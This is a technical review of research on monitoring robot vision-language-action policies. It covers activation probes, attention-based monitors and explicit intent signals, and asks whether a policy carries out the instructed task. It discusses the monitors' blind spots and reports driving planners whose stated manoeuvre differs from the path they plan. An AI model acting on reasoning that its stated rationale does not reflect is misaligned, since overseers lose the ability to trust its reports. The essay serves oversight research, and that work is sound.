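$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe predicts that 70% remains, the score is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold. Running ahead of schedule never triggers an alarm.

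They trained the probe on successful trajectories from six tasks in VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and tested the monitor on 600 runs, half of them failures. Their measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{fail}} > s_{\text{ok}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{fail}} = s_{\text{ok}}).$$

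They evaluated whole runs using the highest score in each run, and single moments using hand labels for when each failure began. One comparison monitor was *SAFE* (2025), which learns to predict failure from a policy's activations in both successful and failed runs.

| Monitor | Whole runs | Single moments | Whole runs, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| SAFE, better version | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
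| Unfamiliar images | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.667 |
| Spread of the policy's possible actions | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 |
| Vision-language model trained on successes and failures | 0.922 | 0.830 | – |

The probe did well given that it needs no examples of failure and takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with about 550 for the vision-language model. But its alarms came late. When the threshold was set so that 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm, the probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through an episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

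Part of the monitor's success may come from elapsed time. The term $t/\mu_T$ grows at every step, so even a probe that always gave the same reading would produce a rising score. A run fails here if it hasn't succeeded by the time limit. If successful runs end as soon as the task is done, failed runs get higher maximum scores just by lasting longer. The comparison didn't include a monitor based only on elapsed time, which would have measured this effect.

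The clock could also explain why the monitor did almost as well on new tasks. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of π0.5 on the same benchmark, found that probes trained on three tasks explained on average only about 37% of the variance in progress on the other tasks.

On a real Franka arm, *Progress Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.78 for its probe at single moments, the best of the monitors tested. But the probe's listed scores for the six tasks average 0.72, compared with 0.76 for a monitor that flags unfamiliar activations. The probe's scores ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, much worse than chance. With only 20 runs per task, these differences are uncertain.

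### Progress on which task?

A progress reading is useful for detecting a wrong task only if it measures progress on the instructed task. *Decoding Task Progress* tested this with a VLABench task in which π0.5 puts a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers changed the fruit in the instruction, for example from pear to peach, the arm still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object, the arm grasped the named fruit in 3 of 18 episodes. The paper reports that the arm went to the old location in the other 15, but its measure can't distinguish a wrong target from a failed grasp, so the arm may have reached for the named fruit in more than three episodes.

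The probe had an $R^2$ of 0.95 on ordinary demonstrations, but its readings were also almost identical when the researchers replayed the same images with a different fruit in the instruction. A monitor using this probe would not have flagged the run as abnormal.

The choice of layer may explain this. The probe uses layer 0, which in the paper's notation is the input to the first transformer layer, before attention has combined words and images. Averaging over $n$ tokens there gives

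$$w^\top \bar z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{image}} w^\top z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{text}} w^\top z_j + \dots$$

Changing the noun changes only the text term, which shifts the reading by the same amount in every frame, so no linear probe on this average can show less progress specifically when the arm is heading for the wrong fruit.

The researchers then trained a probe at layer 10 on pairs of activations from the same frame, $z_t$ with the original instruction and $z'_t$ with a different fruit. The main training penalty was

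$$\left[m(t) + \varphi(z_t) - \varphi(z'_t)\right]_+^2 ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the probe's reading and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty disappears once the reading for the changed instruction, measured as task remaining, is higher by at least the margin $m(t)$. The margin grows during the trajectory, because the two tasks look alike at first. A second penalty kept the probe's readings tied to actual progress.

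The new probe predicted almost no progress when the instruction named another fruit, and normal progress otherwise. But its $R^2$ on ordinary demonstrations was only 0.33. Repeating the training at every layer showed that sensitivity to the instruction was near zero through layer 4 and appeared around layers 5 and 6.

Of the progress probes, this one comes closest to detecting a mismatch, because it responds when the recorded movement doesn't help carry out the instruction. However, in all its training pairs the arm fetched the fruit from the original demonstration. The probe may have learned to detect nouns that are unusual for a scene, in which case it would also raise an alarm when the robot correctly obeyed an unusual request. The researchers didn't test this. They used the layer-0 probe for their monitor, which separated runs with noisy, blurred, recoloured or partly covered images from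 normal runs with an AUROC of 0.960.

They also tried to steer the policy by adding a progress direction at layer 0. This did not change the progress readings at later layers or the actions in the intended way, but they tested only one direction and one strength.

### High accuracy and frequent false alarms

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests whether OpenVLA's activations predict failures shortly before they happen. Mahato and Ren used five LIBERO-Long tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a logistic probe to recognise the steps just before a failure.

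On failed episodes with the covered image, the layer-16 probe had an AUROC of 0.972 for the last 15 steps before failure. A baseline that measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied under small image changes scored 0.496, no better than chance.

The probe's AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, was only 0.352. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, and recall is the fraction of pre-failure steps that trigger an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall. Scoring steps at random would give an AUPRC equal to the fraction of steps that precede a failure.

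The two measures differ because pre-failure steps are rare. If a fraction $p$ of steps precede a failure, and the probe flags a fraction $r$ of those and a fraction $f$ of all others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose 3% of steps precede a failure, and the probe catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of normal steps. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is then only 36%. If failures become ten times rarer and the probe's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, precision falls to 5%. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on those two rates. The published AUPRC comes from failed episodes alone, so precision would probably be lower on a robot that usually succeeds.

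False alarms were frequent. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images, the layer-16 probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 episodes with normal images. But Mahato and Ren counted warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so the count doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt new runs.

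The probe also transferred poorly to another disturbance, in which the camera image shifted from side to side. Its AUROC there was 0.689 and its AUPRC 0.062. Even the 0.972 may be too optimistic, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe could have learned when failures tend to occur in those runs. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations separate the steps in retrospect, not that the probe predicts failures in new episodes.

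The failure label combines wrong objects, drops, stalled movements and timeouts, so an operator couldn't use even a perfect version of this probe to identify when the robot had chosen the wrong task. Also, the wrong-object label applies only after the gripper has closed.

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla found that the best predictor of failure in π0.5 was how confidently a probe could read the direction of the next action. That confidence concerns the details of movement, so it could be high even when the arm is reaching for the wrong object.

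### Using a success signal to choose actions

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* controls for task and elapsed time, then tests whether a probe's output can improve behaviour. The researchers collected 1,400 successful and failed trajectories on LIBERO-Goal. In a successful trajectory of length $T$, they labelled step $t$

$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t},$$

which rises towards 1 as success approaches. Every step of a failed trajectory got a label of zero. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from frozen features.

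The control compared pairs of frames from the same task and timestep whose labels differed by at least 0.20. Over ten runs, π0.5 probes gave the higher score to the correct frame in 92% of pairs on average. Neither task identity nor elapsed time can explain this, because both are equal within each pair. The paper also reports that accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels, but this adds no evidence, because the shuffle is done after training and randomly swaps which frame counts as correct, which gives about 50% for any probe.

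Much of what predicts success is apparently visible in the scene, so a probe can predict it without reading anything specific to the policy's plans. On tasks absent from training, the best features from π0.5 gave an $R^2$ of 0.55, and features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, gave 0.51.

To choose actions, the researchers sampled 16 candidate movements from π0.5 and ran the first five actions of each in a copy of the simulation. If any of these trials completed the task, the selector used the probe to choose among those that did. Otherwise, it put the probe's score for each resulting scene and the simulator's reward on a common scale and added them.

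| Task | π0.5's usual output | Random candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The selected candidates did better on the first two tasks but hardly any better on the drawer. Some of the gain may come from the simulator, since the selector also used its check of which candidates completed the task. A fair test of the probe would compare it with a selector that keeps that check but chooses at random when no candidate succeeds. The method also took more than 20 times as long as generating the usual output and needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it can't run directly on a real robot.

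The success signal isn't reliably tied to the instruction. When the researchers kept the image and changed the goal, one probe scored the original goal higher in only 53.7% of pairs. With another random seed or layer, the average difference slightly favoured the new goal. A high score may therefore mean that the robot is about to complete some task, not necessarily the requested one.

### Object positions and attention

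A monitor can also decode object positions to check whether the robot is handling objects properly. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses a probe to read three-dimensional object positions from a VLA's activations, then applies a set of rules to check whether the object moves with the gripper after a grasp. If the gripper rises and the object stays on the table, the grasp was empty. The system then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that steers the arm away from the failed position, so that the arm can try again.

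This depends on the probe tracking the object and not the arm. The position probes in Kim and colleagues' drawer experiment mostly failed to do this. A probe that tracked the arm could indicate that the milk was rising when the gripper was empty, and the rules would not detect the failure. With reliable positions for every object, the same approach could also show which object the gripper was approaching.

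Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, monitor attention instead. They measure how much attention the policy gives each image patch, weighted by the patch's influence on the action. If $a_p$ is the share for patch $p$ and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of that patch covered by object $o$, the object's share is

$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\,c_{p,o}.$$

The monitor groups the attention shares into four numbers: attention to the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. Because these numbers are defined by role rather than by particular objects, the same monitor works across tasks.

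The monitor uses dynamic time warping to compare the sequence of shares with one from a successful run. It checks whether the sequence matches the successful run so far and whether the whole sequence has appeared. It gives the robot two seconds to settle, then stops it if either measure stays outside its limit for three seconds. Darwish and colleagues set the limits using successful runs only.

They tested OGAM on reworded instructions for the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. It stopped 87–100% of failed runs and 3–5% of successful ones, at median times of 5 to 12 seconds in a 20-second episode. They also applied the same stopping rule to other signals:

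| Share of failures stopped | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Sequence of robot actions | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Activation probe trained on successes and failures | 73% | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| Attention to named objects only | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |

OGAM was the most consistent, but using the robot's actions alone worked at least as well on two of the four policies. π0.5 had only 11 failures and OpenVLA-OFT only 15, so a few runs could change the ranking. OGAM also requires an outline of each object in the image. Replacing the simulator's object outlines with those from an image-segmentation model lowered performance by at most five percentage points, though the gripper's outline still came from the simulator.

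OGAM seems better at detecting wrong targets than clumsy movements. In most of the failures it missed, the policy attended to the correct object but mishandled it. In one failure it caught, the policy's attention moved to the plate when it should have been on a bowl and a drawer, and the monitor stopped the arm after five seconds.

Darwish and colleagues also generated 87 instructions outside the benchmark by combining actions and objects. None of the four policies completed any of them, including the 24 that were feasible, and OpenVLA did or tried one of its trained tasks in 43 of the 87 episodes. In the 23 episodes where OpenVLA engaged with the relevant named object, that object's median share of early attention was 0.26, compared with 0.06 in the others. The attention share separated the two groups with a modest AUROC of 0.79, but the label comes from what the robot did rather than from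 the instruction. OGAM rejected all 87 instructions, but its false alarm rate can't be measured here because no run succeeded.

### What a mismatch monitor would need

None of these monitors names the task the robot is executing. Suppose a probe gave the probability $p_t(c)$ that the robot is executing task $c$ at step $t$. If $g$ is the instructed task, the alarm score would be

$$m_t = 1 - p_t(g).$$

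The instruction gives $g$, so the hard part is estimating $p_t$. The probe's training labels have to come from what the arm does, because a probe for the named target, like those of Jiang and colleagues, would nearly always agree with the instruction and the alarm would almost never go off. The symbolic-state probes for OpenVLA include a label for the object the gripper should move towards, but their data came from successful episodes, where the instructed and executed targets are the same.

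The probe also needs a way to report that the robot is doing something outside its list of tasks or acting without a valid request. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that reached for a bottle of salad dressing after researchers had removed it from the scene. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the policy still fetched the salad dressing.

Conflict trials are the right test, as long as the robot obeys in some of them. Otherwise an alarm that goes off for every unusual instruction would get a perfect score. Researchers should also report missed mismatches and false alarms separately.

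Mismatches are probably much rarer in normal use than in these trials. If they occur in one run in 100, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly stops 5% of the other runs, only about 15% of its stops will be correct.

The alarm must also come early enough to stop the arm before it touches the wrong object. In the two-bowl experiment by Li and colleagues, the gripper closed at a median step between 37 and 51. OGAM's earliest possible stop is at five seconds, or step 50 in its simulation. The tasks differ, but a monitor with that delay could easily be too late to prevent a grasp. In the two-bowl experiment, π0.5 produced new activations only once every ten steps, so a monitor would get four or five readings before the gripper closed.

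The most useful reading would come from the first set of activations, before the arm moves. In π0.5, the best place to probe may be the action expert, which receives the random noise, but not its last layers, because they mostly hold the movement itself.

Finally, the probe has to work better than monitors that watch the robot. *FIT-MAC* (2026) uses a vision-language model to find the requested object, then checks the gripper's movement and its position relative to that object. It can detect an approach to the wrong target and redirect the arm without reading any activations. In one case, however, it selected the wrong bowl and caused the robot to grasp it. *CARE* (2026) uses a 3D monitor to judge whether the robot's execution needs correcting, with 96% accuracy on a task with many kinds of objects. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) combines images, robot state and past actions into a single warning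 signal.

If an activation probe identifies the ketchup task only once the arm is clearly heading for the ketchup, a camera could do the same job and would be easier to check. The probe would tell us more than a camera if it correctly identified the task before the arm moved, or while the arm was approaching two cartons side by side and could still reach for either.

Even a perfect mismatch monitor would not flag a robot for carrying out a request it should have refused. Robot training may also make harmful requests harder to detect from activations. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that linear probes separated harmful from harmless instructions less well after robot training in two model families, though they caution that the information may still be there in another form.

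## Policies trained to carry an explicit intent signal

Developers trained most of the policies discussed so far only to reproduce movements, so any representation of intent inside them is a by-product. They can instead train a policy to carry an explicit intent signal, either as extra vectors in the action network or as a sentence that the policy generates before it moves. Such a signal should send the arm to the milk when someone asks for milk, even in a scene where the arm always reached for the ketchup during training.

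### A teacher that describes what a movement achieves

In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) add an intent signal to GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 using a method they call Intention Distillation (INDI). They define intent as the local objective of the next stretch of movement, such as getting the gripper around the carrot, so the term covers the current stage of a task as well as the choice of task.

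Robot recordings have no intent labels, so a second model generates them. This teacher, NVIDIA's vision-language model Cosmos-Reason2-8B, receives the current image, the instruction, a rough text summary of the arm's motion and a video of the next 1.6 seconds. Its prompt asks for one sentence that describes what changes for the objects and leaves out low-level motion.

Lee and colleagues use the teacher's internal activations, rather than the sentence it writes, as the main training target. They take the middle-layer activations over the input tokens, split them into eight consecutive groups, and average each group to get eight target vectors $I^\star_k$. Because the teacher generates text from left to right, these activations cannot depend on the sentence it writes afterwards. They reflect how the teacher processed the evidence, including the motion summary, so the targets contain some motor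 detail. Targets taken from the teacher's written response gave 79.5% success, compared with 85.5% for the input activations.

### How the signal reaches the arm

The backbone stays frozen, and training changes only the action decoder. Eight learnable vectors, called intent queries, join the decoder's sequence of tokens. They attend to the backbone's output, the robot's joint readings and each other, but not to the noisy movement that the decoder is refining. Halfway through the decoder, a small network $P$ maps their activations $h_k$ into the teacher's space, and a loss pulls them towards the targets:

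$$\mathcal{L}_I = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\left[1 - \cos\left(P(h_k),\, I^\star_k\right)\right].$$

The action tokens attend to the intent queries and to two other groups of tokens, the "groundings", which predict the teacher's sentence and the image at the end of the segment.

The action tokens could still ignore all this and read the scene and the words straight from the backbone. In a random half of training updates, INDI therefore blocks that direct route, so what the images and words contribute has to pass through the intent queries. In those updates it also runs the later layers a second time with intent states from a different training example. If $D_{\text{right}}$ is the prediction error with the matching intent and $D_{\text{swap}}$ the error with the wrong one, the extra loss is

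$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}} = \max\left(0,\; 0.05 + D_{\text{right}} - D_{\text{swap}}\right).$$

If the error is 0.30 with the correct intent and 0.32 with the wrong one, the loss is 0.03, and it reaches zero once the wrong intent raises the error to 0.35. The decoder therefore has to respond to what the intent states contain. However, the loss depends only on how much the wrong intent worsens the prediction of the original movement, so a decoder that responds to it with a useless movement does as well as one that carries out the other example's task.

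At run time the teacher is not used, and the direct route is available again. The intent queries still do not receive the decoder's random noise, which often determined the task in Jang and colleagues' trials with an empty instruction. If the noise also determined the task in an INDI policy, the first intent state would be identical whichever task followed, so that state could not have determined the task.

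### Gains and ablations

On SimplerEnv-Bridge, which uses four simulated tasks to test policies trained on real recordings, INDI raised the average success of GR00T N1.7 from 64.3% to 84.7% and that of π0.5 from 52.3% to 58.8%. On the 24 tasks of RoboCasa Kitchen, another simulated benchmark, the gains were 6.2 and 6.5 points. On a real two-armed robot, average success across familiar scenes, new objects and distractors rose from 62.0% to 68.7%.

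The ablations use GR00T N1.7 on SimplerEnv-Bridge, with a single evaluation run of 50 episodes per task:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| No added signal | 61.5% |
| Same extra tokens, no intent target or mismatch loss | 57.0% |
| Final image of the segment as the target | 68.0% |
| Teacher's intent without the groundings | 76.0% |
| Full INDI | 85.5% |
| Full INDI, direct route never blocked in training | 70.0% |
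| Full INDI without the mismatch loss | 74.0% |
| Full INDI with Qwen3.5-9B as teacher | 54.5% |

Extra capacity does not explain the gain, and the choice of teacher matters a lot. The targets from Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model, all pointed in nearly the same direction, so the decoder could reach a low loss with an almost constant output.

The results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Success at putting an eggplant in a basket rose from 30% to 100% in this run and accounts for most of the improvement. Removing the mismatch loss cut success at stacking cubes from 74% to 30% but hardly changed success at the other three tasks.

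### Swapping the intent state

Setting the intent states to zero lowered success from 85.5% to 45.5%, so the decoder does use them. To test what they contain, Lee and colleagues found the directions $U$ that distinguish the four tasks' average activations and overwrote only that part of the state:

$$h' = h + U\left(U^\top \mu_{\text{donor}} - U^\top h\right),$$

where $\mu_{\text{donor}}$ is the average activation for the task they wanted to inject. They applied the edit to the intent and grounding tokens at nine successive decoder blocks. With content from the robot's own task, success averaged 84.5%. It was 45.2% with content from another task and 1.0% with random noise.

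All three figures measure success at the robot's original task. Lee and colleagues do not count how often the robot carried out the injected task, which may usually have been impossible because the four tasks involve different objects. The wrong content worsened performance, but the robot still finished its original task in almost half of those trials, about as often as with no intent state. If the intent state determined which task the robot executes, that figure should have been close to zero, or the robot should have carried out the injected task.

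In a separate test on recorded segments, the swap did redirect the decoder's prediction of the final image, which best matched the injected task's outcome in 78.6% of cases and the original outcome in 0.1%. The network's internal forecast can therefore follow the injected task even when there is no evidence that the arm does.

Editing the stage of the task had a clearer effect on behaviour than editing the choice of task, because the robot did something recognisable from the injected stage. When late-stage content was injected in the spoon task, the arm moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper, as if it were already holding the spoon. With early-stage content in the carrot task, it hovered over the carrot and never grasped it. These are selected rollouts, and even content from the correct stage lowered success to between 32% and 70% on the three tasks reported.

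Some evidence also suggests that the intent state is more than a summary of movement. At matched points in an episode, intent states from the same task done with dissimilar movements were more alike (average similarity 0.150) than those from different tasks done with similar movements (−0.017). But episodes of the same task also share objects, so the similarity may come from the scene.

### Bridge Tokens that hold task and movement together

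*PAIR* adds tokens between the backbone and the action expert without any label for intent. It first trains an autoencoder on demonstrated movements, with random steps masked out and noise added, so that the autoencoder's code has to capture how a movement hangs together. Eight learnable queries, one for each step of the coming movement, then draw information from the backbone. Training pulls the resulting Bridge Tokens $B$ towards the autoencoder's code for the demonstrated movement. The policy adds them to the action tokens $X$ before the expert's first block:

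$$\tilde X = X + \tanh(G(B)) \odot P(B),$$

where $P$ is a learned projection and $G$ sets how strongly each token contributes. At run time the autoencoder is gone, and the policy computes the Bridge Tokens from its usual inputs.

Linear probes identified the LIBERO-Spatial task with 87.8% accuracy from the Bridge Tokens, against 35.2% from the autoencoder's code. Probes also sorted movement into eight coarse types, with 91.5% accuracy from the Bridge Tokens and 94.1% from the code. One set of tokens can therefore hold both task and movement information in linearly readable form.

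The task and movement probes may rely partly on the same directions, because each task has its typical movements, so these results don't show that the two kinds of information are separable. *PAIR* doesn't report testing whether the task is still readable after the directions that predict movement are removed. Even in the unmodified policy, which has no Bridge Tokens, a probe on the action tokens identified the task with 97.0% accuracy after the first block. Bridge Tokens differ in making detailed movement readable before the expert runs.

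The scene shortcut also remains open, since the 87.8% could mostly reflect LIBERO-Spatial's layouts. The same measurement on LIBERO-Goal would be more informative.

The performance results suggest that the benefit comes from movement information. *PAIR* raised average LIBERO success from 97.3% to 98.4%, but success was 97.2% without the pull towards the movement code. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes one aspect of the test conditions at a time, success rose by 8.1 points under new camera angles and by only 0.5 under changed instructions. In the real-robot tests, success at placing an object in the named bowl rose by 15 points, but each of the seven tasks had its own policy, so the tests could not show whether a policy uses the tokens to choose between tasks.

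### Writing the subtask down

In π0.5, the subtask that the model writes before it moves replaces the original request as the input to the movement step. Black and colleagues express this as two factors,

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\,\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the request ("put away the dishes"), $\hat\ell$ the subtask the model writes ("pick up the plate"), $o$ the observation and $a$ the movement. They trained the first step on subtasks that people had labelled by hand, and on sessions in which experts directed a robot by giving it one subtask after another.

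Some systems withhold the overall instruction from the action model, but *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) provides it along with the subtask, so the action model could bypass the subtask. In *Actions as Language* (2025), the model writes a subtask, then a motion plan, then the action itself, all as text, which puts task and motor detail in different sentences. In all these designs, the action step also receives the image, so the scene can still override the text.

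The written subtask seems to affect what the robot does. Black and colleagues varied the source of π0.5's subtasks while keeping its movement generation the same. The full model did best, ahead of a human expert who chose the subtasks, and GPT-4 did worst. However, the second-best version was trained on subtask labels but wrote no subtask at run time, acting directly on the request. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on the labels, and a good score is weak evidence that the robot relies on the subtask it writes. That subtask can also be wrong. Black and colleagues report that subtask prediction is easily distracted. For example, the robot repeatedly opened and closed a drawer while putting things away.

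In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to write plans. On familiar LIBERO tasks its plans were always correct, and most failures came from actions that did not carry them out. In one example, the plan named the soup but the arm grasped the cream cheese. To reduce these failures, the researchers sampled several action sequences, simulated each one, and had a vision-language model pick the outcome that best matched the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks, so the policy could often produce a movement that fitted its plan but didn't reliably choose it. However, their measure compares the plan with the outcome, so a fumbled grasp of the soup also counts as a mismatch.

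Stated intent is easier to check in driving, because a stated manoeuvre is easy to compare with a planned path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy reached its decision. They trained one planner to minimise the error of its path and another to also keep its reasoning consistent with that path. On about 20,000 held-out scenes, the language model Gemini judged that the stated manoeuvre matched the path in 73.6% of cases for the first planner and 82.5% for the second. When they edited a cyclist into the road, the first planner wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

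Even perfect agreement between text and action would not show that the action depends on the text. Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy can compute its action by a route that bypasses the text and still write something that fits. The decisive test is to overwrite the text. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the path should turn right, whatever the image suggested. They present this as the condition for faithful reasoning, but train on consistency because interventions are impractical to optimise directly. In their test with 66 edited hazards, the consistency-trained planner recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in five scenes (7.6%), against three (4.5%) for the other planner.

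### When the scene suggests another task

None of these studies reports conflict trials in which the signal indicates one task and the scene is familiar from a different one. Their training also doesn't rule out that the signal comes from the scene. By Li and colleagues' argument about policies that ignore instructions, a network can infer the intent vector, the Bridge Tokens or the subtask from the image alone if every training scene has one task. INDI's mismatch loss doesn't prevent this, because it ties the intent state to the movement, not to the instruction.

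In the ketchup scene, an INDI policy asked for milk could therefore form a "ketchup" state and fetch the ketchup. The signal would not match the request, but it would still determine the executed task, so it would at least be useful to a monitor. A policy that writes subtasks could fail in two ways. It could write "pick up the ketchup", which anyone can check against the request, or it could write "pick up the milk" and reach for the ketchup. The second failure is a real risk after narrow training. In Jiang and colleagues' trials, π0.5 mostly went for a different object from the one named in the sentence it was given, and a sentence it had written itself would reach the action expert in much the same way.

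Written subtasks have the best supporting evidence, though it comes from scenes where the policy had no learned habit to overcome. Black and colleagues found that in kitchens new to the robot, π0.5 picked the named object more often as they increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training samples constant. Text is also the easiest signal to test. A researcher could keep the ketchup scene and the request unchanged, replace "ketchup" with "milk" in the written subtask, and count how often the arm fetches the milk, including from a new position. Doing the same count for INDI would require scenes that contain the objects of both tasks.
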